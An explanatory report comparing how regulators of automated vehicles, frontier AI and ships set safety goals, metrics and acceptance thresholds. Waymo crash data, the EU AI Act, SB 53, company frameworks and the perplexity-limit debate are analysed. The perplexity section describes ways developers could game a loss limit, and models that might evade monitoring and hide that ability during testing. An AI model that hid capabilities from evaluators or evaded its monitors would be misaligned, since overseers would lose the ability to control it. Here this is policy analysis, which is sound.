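The EU has set both a safety goal for automated vehicles and an indicative numerical limit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, travel a fixed route between hubs or park themselves. Manufacturers have to show that the driving system is free of "unreasonable risk", which means more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. As adopted in August 2022, the regulation also gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. It remains in force, and an amendment of March 2026 adds detailed requirements for automated parking, according to ERTICO, a transport technology partnership.

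A limit on deaths per hour allows slow vehicles more deaths per mile than fast ones. A shuttle that averages 15 miles per hour is allowed one death per 150 million miles, while a car that averages 45 is allowed one per 450 million. Road tests before sale also can't show that vehicles meet the limit, because 100 vehicles would have to run day and night for 34 years without a death to show it with 95 percent confidence.

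The UN rules are closer to the British approach. The draft quoted by the Department for Transport requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must have a safety management system and present a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. Authorities also assess the manufacturer's test methods. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle regulations, the UN's vehicle forum adopted the rules as Regulation 185 at its session of 22 to 26 June 2026. The department expected them to come into force in early 2027.

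### How far a car must drive to prove itself

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles automated cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that, by the usual formula for tests without a failure, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

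Measuring the death rate itself, to within 20 percent, takes far longer. The fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths at the human rate. That would take the same hundred cars 400 years. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, asked why anyone would use only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. The objection to the 400 years is fair, but a fleet of that size would be carrying the public long before the result was known, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test driving alone can't show safety before release still holds.

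The number of miles needed depends heavily on which harm is counted. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles according to GlobalSpec, so a fleet could support the same claim about injuries after roughly four million miles without one. The regulator would learn much sooner whether the cars injure fewer people, but would have to assume that they also kill fewer.

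### One fleet, several verdicts

When RAND published its report, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. That is almost exactly RAND's distance, but it doesn't establish whether Waymo has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. At the rate RAND used, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison. That rate also includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's analysis covers only city streets. Waymo itself considers the distance too short to draw conclusions about deaths.

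The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for the average driver in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it, and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis.

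The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, did its own study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) finds that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68 percent. That reduction was only 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers'.

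| Metric | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Deaths | Too few miles to tell |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer (Waymo) |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer (Waymo), 81% fewer (IIHS) |
| Crashes that people would normally report to the police | 68% fewer (IIHS) |
| Any contact that a company must report | No comparable human figure |
| Breaking traffic rules | Not part of either analysis |

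A regulator who counted every reported contact might have concluded that Waymo's driverless cars were worse than human drivers. Until 2025, US rules required companies to report incidents as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. IIHS judged that only 22 percent of the 736 crashes in its cleaned-up data for all companies were serious enough for a person to report. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless cars, comparing all their contacts with police records of human crashes would make Waymo look about 45 percent worse than people instead of 68 percent better.

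Counting in different units can cause a similar mistake. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. If someone counts crashed vehicles for Waymo but crashes for human drivers, a fleet that drives exactly like humans will look nearly 80 percent more dangerous.

Some of Waymo's advantage may come from how it is measured. Waymo raises the human injury figure because people don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74 percent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Waymo replies that its cars also have 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag opens, and its airbags open even when the car is empty. Neither problem comes close to explaining the whole difference.

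The more serious limitation is that Waymo compares its cars with average drivers, while the standard in British law is a careful and competent driver. Suppose drunk or distracted people drive 10 percent of all miles and cause half of all crashes. The other drivers then crash at 56 percent of the average rate, so a car with 30 percent fewer crashes than average would still crash more often than these careful drivers. Waymo would pass easily on these invented figures. Nobody can do the calculation with real figures, because crash records may show who was drunk, but no one knows how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Parliament chose a goal that makes sense to most people, but existing crash data can't directly test whether a car meets it.

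Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough before each software release, using its own acceptance criteria. It does not present the crash analysis as proof that they are. The crash data combine many releases, so they may reveal little about a fault in the newest one.

### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway driving in the rest of the country.

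The DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action, which evidently hadn't solved the problem. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo stressed there was no collision and nobody was hurt at the construction site.

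Both of those statements can be true. Waymo's crash statistics would have missed the problem because they leave out freeways and count only crashes. Even a complete count of freeway crashes might have stayed at zero for a long time. If one in 500 such incursions injures a worker, the first 100 have an 82 percent chance of injuring nobody.

The British draft would have covered both kinds of conduct. One principle requires cars to comply with temporary restrictions such as roadworks, and another requires them to respond safely to instructions from emergency services. But the draft doesn't specify how many violations are too many. The Act requires only that a car have an "acceptably low" risk of committing a traffic infraction. The DMV didn't give a permitted rate either when it explained the ban. Three cars in one closure could indicate a dangerous fault, or a rare one if the fleet had passed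 thousands of closures correctly. The earlier incidents make a dangerous fault more plausible, since Waymo had already tried to fix the problem.

The ban may also make people less safe. If Waymo's cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are on city streets, passengers who switch to ordinary taxis face a higher risk of injury. Waymo has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a comparison. But construction workers gain nothing from a passenger's safer journey, and an average over all road users could hide a rise in their risk. Under the British draft, manufacturers should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

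A regulator could turn this kind of conduct into a metric by counting violations per thousand closures or police stops that the cars encounter. California has begun to collect part of the data. Its 2026 rules let police cite a company for moving violations by its vehicles, Sierra Daily News reports. But an officer has to be there to see a violation, so the DMV would get a more complete count from the cars' own recordings. It would also need the number of closures the cars handled correctly, and a similar count for human drivers if it wanted to hold Waymo to the standard of a careful human driver.

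## General-purpose AI: what legislators and companies have fixed so far

California can ask how often Waymo's cars drive into construction zones because a driverless car does one job, in public, and records it on camera. The state also regulates general-purpose AI models, but it has no comparable count for them because people use them for many purposes. Like the EU and South Korea, California uses the amount of computation in a model's training to decide which models its law covers, and has not set a limit on how much risk those models may pose.

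### The EU AI Act: a goal, a trigger and nothing in between

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The proposal dealt with AI systems built for particular uses, such as screening job applicants. A company that sells a high-risk system must reduce the risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so the company usually decides this itself, and no outside body checks the decision before many of these systems are sold.

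The proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them in the final negotiations in 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular. The strictest rules concern "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a highly capable model will do serious and widespread harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Legislators used training compute to decide which models those rules apply to, and set the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

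This number only helps determine which models the Act's systemic-risk rules cover. A company whose model crosses it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its test results or number of business users, and it can amend the threshold without a new law. Once a model is covered, the company must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify how far the company must reduce the risks.

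The Commission added two compute figures in guidelines of July 2025. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate text, images or video. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. If the original took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, another company could retrain it with just under 10<sup>25</sup> without becoming responsible under this rule. That much retraining could easily remove the model's safeguards, since removing them usually takes far less compute than training the model did.

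For high-risk systems, the Commission left the details to technical standards. In 2023 it asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Ziosi and colleagues note that the existing international standards for managing AI risk mostly address narrow systems, so the committees had few precedents for models with many uses.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside products such as lifts and medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because companies would otherwise have had to comply without the standards. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models, by contrast, began to apply on schedule in August 2025. Anyone can compare a compute estimate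 with 10<sup>25</sup>, but a company can't show that its remaining risk is acceptable until somebody has worked out what evidence is needed.

### The Code of Practice: companies write their own criteria

A code of practice fills part of this gap for general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, which published the final version in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

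Under that chapter, a company must "describe and justify" how it will determine whether its model's systemic risks are acceptable. For each risk, it must "define appropriate systemic risk tiers". The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities", must be measurable, and must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Adding estimates of risk is optional. The company must also leave a safety margin, and may proceed with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

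The Code fixes more than the Act does. It requires every signatory to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. It also specifies what kind of metric to use. Companies must define a risk tier that their current model has not reached, which forces them to think about the next model before they build it. But the Code leaves companies to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

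Suppose a company sets a measurable, capability-based tier at the ability to break into a typical hospital's network without human help. If 1,000 criminals try to use such a model to do this, safeguards that stop 90 percent of them let 100 through, and safeguards that stop 99.9 percent let one through. One signatory could choose the first standard and another the second, and each could write a justification. The Commission's AI Office may object to a weak justification, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking the Act. But it has no published level of risk to hold them to, so the first real limits may come from arguments over individual companies' documents.

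### California and New York: how bad, but not how likely

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines the harm more precisely than the AI Act does. A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

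The definition specifies how severe the harm must be but not how probable. A 1 in 10 chance of such an incident is surely "material" and a one in a billion chance surely isn't, but the law sets no cutoff between them. The definition also applies to each incident separately, so thirty attacks that each injured 40 people would not count as catastrophic, even though they would injure 1,200 people in total.

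California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning, and places the heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, review it at least once a year, and follow it. California therefore enforces thresholds that the companies have chosen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the fine is up to $1 million per violation, but that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. For example, a promise only to "consider" a pause is hard to break.

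The 10<sup>26</sup> threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report very large training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators had begun to use the number. It may already be too high. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If McCandlish counts operations the way California's law does, those models aren't frontier models under that law, however capable they are. The law still covers a developer that has trained even one larger model, but the law's duties for each new frontier model would not apply to the smaller ones.

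SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The legislature then decides. The department doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk or suggest what probability of catastrophe would be too high. The yearly review can therefore keep the law's coverage up to date without bringing the state closer to deciding what level of risk is acceptable.

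New York came closer to setting an acceptance threshold. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have applied this threshold even though it had no number. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

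### South Korea and China: different orders

South Korea's parliament chose the metric first and left the number to the government. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any AI system whose training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree. The government chose 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the law took effect in January 2026. Setting the number by decree makes it easier to change, but parliament committed itself to compute before the government had decided how much should trigger the duties.

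Among these governments, only China has set numerical acceptance thresholds. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the Chinese public to keep out illegal content and uphold "core socialist values". In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a test for compliance. A company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and must get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer.

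The Chinese government set the goal first, and its standards committee set the metric and the thresholds together six months later. A model that refuses everything would pass the first refusal test but fail the second.

Setting numbers was easier here because the harm is the answer itself. An examiner can read an answer and decide whether it breaks the rules, without estimating how many deaths it will cause. Much of the goal concerns political censorship, so whether it is a good goal is a separate question. The 90 percent pass mark would be poorly suited to catastrophic risks. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and pass, even if one of them were a working recipe for a biological weapon. China's broader AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, covers misuse and loss of control but sets no comparable pass mark for them.

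### What company frameworks contain

The EU and California both rely on companies' own frameworks, so what those frameworks contain matters a great deal. The three best-known frameworks all use capability thresholds.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could open new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An incident that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under California's law but below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

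Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case for the remaining risk, and an internal committee decides whether to accept it. The September 2025 revision added harmful manipulation to the list of risks.

Anthropic made the largest change, in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026). Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves some of the strictest safeguards into the second group. In return, Anthropic promised to publish goals for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models. The argument for the change is that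 a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But the change also shows how easily a company can move a threshold it set for itself.

None of the three frameworks gives a maximum probability of severe harm. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, often because its framework used words such as "severe" without defining them.

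A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, which suggests that much of the shortfall is a matter of choice. But it would score only 39 percent on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes tolerances and thresholds, compared with 75 percent on governance. Companies can readily appoint a risk officer, as banks do, but nobody has yet shown a convincing way to link a test score to a probability of disaster.

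The scores measure only what companies have written down, so a company that behaves better than its document gets no credit. SaferAI also scored the companies against a framework that its own staff had helped to develop, and first published the results in December 2025, two months before Anthropic's revision. Even so, readers can easily check the central finding against the documents. SaferAI's researchers conclude that the frameworks work better for a company's own planning than for letting others hold it to account, which is the purpose legislators have since given them.

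### The White House Accord: auditors before standards

The US federal government has instead backed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. It is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

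The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the dates in early December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

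The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they must have any standards. An AI auditor who starts work on 1 January may have only a roadmap to compare the company with, whereas a financial auditor compares a company's accounts with accounting rules that somebody else has written.

A month makes little difference in itself. The schedule sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out, so they can wait for the standards. An early start may even help, because an auditor who sees a draft can warn that nobody could check a requirement such as "robust monitoring". But the auditor would then have helped to write the rules it judges a company against, and that company pays for the work.

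The content of the standards matters more than the date. Each company sets its own standards, and the published commitments include no metric, no level of acceptable risk, and no safety goal beyond monitoring "model safety". If one company required a human to review 1 percent of the conversations that its software flags as dangerous, and another required 50 percent, both could pass their audits. The auditors would usefully confirm that each company does what it promised, but they would not establish whether either level of review is enough to keep people safe.

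### Perplexity: a metric in search of a limit

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed perplexity as a metric that all developers could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Eight days later, OpenAI proposed a goal in *People must remain in control of the future*. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argued for limits on how capable "superintelligence" becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they passed each limit.

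To measure perplexity, a tester gives a model a text it has not seen and records the probability p<sub>i</sub> that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>

perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>

If the model gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 every time, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability is a perplexity that developers promise not to go below.

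Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so perplexity can serve as a warning sign of abilities that nobody yet knows how to test for. This would be an advantage over capability thresholds, which cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, does not know what they will be, and wants developers to commit to a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One possible condition for going beyond that limit is a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

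The proposal thus bases a threshold on what people can supervise rather than on an estimate of harm, but it doesn't yet set the threshold. Altman and Brockman call for "evolving limits", which Downes (2026), in the short commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that evolves whenever the leading company reaches it would limit nothing, but the criticism is too harsh for a first proposal.

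Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

First, loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for solving problems well. The table uses figures that Faisal reports from Kaplan's reply. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

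| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so the measure would have missed almost all the progress in between.

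Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used models that anyone can download to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that held under a limit, a year's progress would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 months to almost three years. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading companies' models, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

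Kaplan's second objection is that loss is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, developers could change their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable, with almost no downside. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, and it would comply with any limit.

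An auditor would notice the missing letter, but subtler changes might be hard to tell from honest design choices. Even without cheating, companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. One divides the text into 1,500 tokens and has a loss of 0.8 per token, while the other divides it into 2,000 and has a loss of 0.6. A limit of 0.7 would stop only the second. A fairly simple solution is to test every model on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble such a text, but point out that Pachocki doesn't say who would do the judging.

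The third drawback is that a limit meant to keep people in control could make control harder. If it covers only pretraining, developers will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is much closer to the goal of human control than perplexity is, since a model that can evade its monitors is by definition harder to control. It may also be harder to measure, because a model that is good at evasion might hide that ability during testing. Kaplan proposes that outside auditors work inside the companies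 to check the figures.

Larsen and colleagues accept most of the objections but support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme. They worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so capabilities could jump as soon as somebody relaxed or broke the limit. They still expect the limit to gain time, and companies could amend a flawed standard once it existed. This is a reasonable case for starting with an imperfect metric, provided the companies also agree on who may amend it.

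Altman has linked the proposal to the White House Accord, under which companies promised to develop safety standards. OpenAI and Anthropic now largely agree on the goal and have both published data on the metric, but neither has named a metric value at which it would stop.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Goal | Metric | Threshold | Who sets the acceptable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Protect health, safety and fundamental rights | Left to standards, which are late | None | The company |
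| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Reduce systemic risk | Training compute | 10<sup>25</sup> operations (trigger) | Left open |
| EU Code of Practice | Keep systemic risk acceptable | Model capabilities | Tiers that each company defines | The company |
| California, SB 53 | Prevent incidents with more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Training compute and revenue | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million (triggers) | The company |
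| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's after amendment | As in California | As in California | The company, since the ban on "unreasonable risk" was dropped |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Safe AI, in general terms | Training compute, chosen by parliament | 10<sup>26</sup> operations (trigger), chosen by the government | The company |
| China, public chatbots | Keep out illegal content | Share of acceptable test answers | 90 percent (acceptance) | The standards committee |
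| Company frameworks | Prevent severe harm | Capability tests | Capability levels | The company |
| White House Accord | Model safety, in general terms | None | None, only deadlines | The company |
| OpenAI's proposal | Keep people in control | Perplexity and other measures | Not yet chosen | Developers jointly |

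## Does the goal have to come before the metric?

South Korea's parliament made training compute the metric in its AI law while stating the goal only in general terms. A critic of this order could argue as follows:

1. A metric is good or bad only in relation to a goal.
2. A regulator without a clear goal will choose whatever is easy to count.
3. A metric is hard to replace once a regulator has adopted it.
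4. The regulator should therefore settle the goal before choosing the metric.

If regulators could easily replace a bad metric, they could choose one before setting a goal and correct any mistake later. The argument for setting the goal first therefore holds only if metrics are both easy to choose badly and hard to change.

### Values before options

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who helped draw up the five properties of a good measure, defends a similar order for decisions in general. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), he writes that people usually list their options first and only then ask what they want. He calls this backward, because an option matters only as a means to something people value.

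Keeney gives air pollution standards as an example. The people who draft them have usually focused on one metric, the concentration of each pollutant in parts per million. If they first asked the people affected what they cared about, they would also hear about health, visibility and jobs. Two standards that allow the same concentration of a toxic gas may allow very different amounts of haze, and a regulator who measures only the gas would miss the difference.

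Keeney accepts that it helps to go back and forth between values and options, as the ICH guideline does for the aims and methods of drug trials. One reason is that people are bad at listing their own aims. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked people to write down their objectives for a decision and then showed them a longer list. The participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own, and they considered the missing ones about as important as the ones they had listed. This is a good reason to spend time on the goal before choosing a metric, but it also suggests that the first version of the goal will be incomplete.

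### Goal-based rules for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has built a system of rules around this order. In the 1990s its Maritime Safety Committee concluded that detailed rules could not keep up with new ship designs. IMO's *Goal-based standards* describes the alternative, in which IMO sets the goals and others write detailed rules to meet them. The system for large oil tankers and bulk carriers has five levels.

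| Level | Example | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A ship must be safe and environmentally friendly throughout its design life | IMO |
| Functional requirement | The design life must be at least 25 years in North Atlantic conditions | IMO |
| Verification | Auditors check whether the detailed rules satisfy the two levels above | Audit teams that IMO appoints |
| Detailed rules | Minimum thickness of the steel in the hull | Classification societies or national authorities |
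| Industry practice | A shipyard's procedures for checking its welds | Industry |

Classification societies are private bodies that inspect ships and write technical rules for them. The auditors examine these rules, not individual ships, and ask whether a hull that meets the rules would also meet the goal. Nobody had answered that question about the symptom checker's limit of 20 errors.

IMO started work on verification before its goals were final. In 2006 the committee approved the goals and functional requirements "subject to further adjustments" that might be needed as it worked out how to verify compliance, according to Marine Link's *IMO Makes Progress on Goal Based Standards* (2006). It adopted the standards in 2010, and they apply to ships with building contracts signed from July 2016 onwards.

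The audits do find mistakes. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* describes an Indonesian classification society whose rules had failed on ten points. The committee accepted in 2026 that the society had corrected all ten, but one delegation wanted to keep a point about wave data open because the society still seemed to be using a newer dataset without having documented what difference this made. If a society assumes waves that are too small, a hull can meet every thickness requirement and still be too weak for the North Atlantic. The audits can't yet show that the system produces ships that are safer over their 25-year lifetime, because the first ships it covers have served less than half of that time.

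### The code for autonomous ships

IMO has extended the approach to cargo ships that sail with little or no crew. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports that the committee adopted a code for them in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July, but countries may choose whether to apply it.

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* sets as its goal the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship", but gives no figure for that level. A company that wants approval has to develop evaluation criteria from the code's goals, its functional requirements and a risk assessment, and agree them with the authorities of the country where it registers the ship. The metric therefore comes after the goal and is set separately for each ship. This lets the criteria fit the ship, but two countries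 could accept very different criteria. One might count near misses in thousands of simulated voyages, while another might only check that the ship stops safely when it loses contact with the shore.

IMO wants to learn from voluntary use before it makes the code binding. It plans to adopt the binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, although several delegations considered this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The group that finalised the code ran out of time to design the learning phase, so the committee postponed that work to its session in December 2026. The code therefore took effect before IMO had decided what countries should record about these ships, so data from the first voyages may not be comparable.

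Stating the goals first doesn't make them consistent. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, notes that the code defines autonomy as operation without human intervention but also requires human oversight and control. A regulator who counted how often an onshore operator intervened wouldn't know whether a high number meant good oversight or poor automation. This supports the claim that a metric is good or bad only in relation to a goal.

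### Can people know their goals in advance?

People often measure useful things before they have a goal. Police recorded car crashes for decades before anyone wrote a safety goal for driverless cars. Because researchers recorded more than the FDA's metric required, they discovered that a diabetes drug increased heart failure. But recording something is different from making it the test of compliance. Waymo's cars can look safer or more dangerous than human drivers depending on which contacts are counted, and the data alone aren't enough to decide which ones should be.

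The political scientist Charles Lindblom raised a more fundamental objection in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that officials can't settle their values first, because people don't know how much of one thing they would give up for another until they face a concrete choice. Officials can say which of two policies they prefer when one offers a little more of the first thing, the other offers a little more of the second, and the two are otherwise the same. That choice expresses their values more precisely than any general ranking could. Lindblom added that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. American liberals supported extending old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programmes, while conservatives supported it to reduce union demands for private pensions.

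The symptom checker shows why this is plausible. Suppose that in a million consultations, one app misses 20 emergencies and sends 30,000 people to hospital unnecessarily, while another misses 30 emergencies and sends 10,000. A regulator who prefers the first app accepts 20,000 more unnecessary hospital visits to catch ten more emergencies, or 2,000 visits for each. Hardly anyone could have named that figure before comparing the two apps.

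Still, the regulator can make this comparison only if somebody has counted the unnecessary visits. Otherwise the first app looks better. Lindblom's argument is strong against fixing the exact trade-off in advance, but much weaker against deciding early which harms matter and to whom. His method also relies on small steps that officials can correct, and on people speaking up when a policy hurts them. It works poorly when the first mistake could kill thousands of people who don't know beforehand that they will be the victims.

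Ziosi and colleagues also doubt that anyone can fix objectives for frontier AI in advance. They point out that it is hard to tell when an organisation knows enough to set objectives, because developers keep changing the systems and an unexpected discovery may change what the organisation wants to achieve. They list the timing of objectives as an open problem that traditional risk management has not solved.

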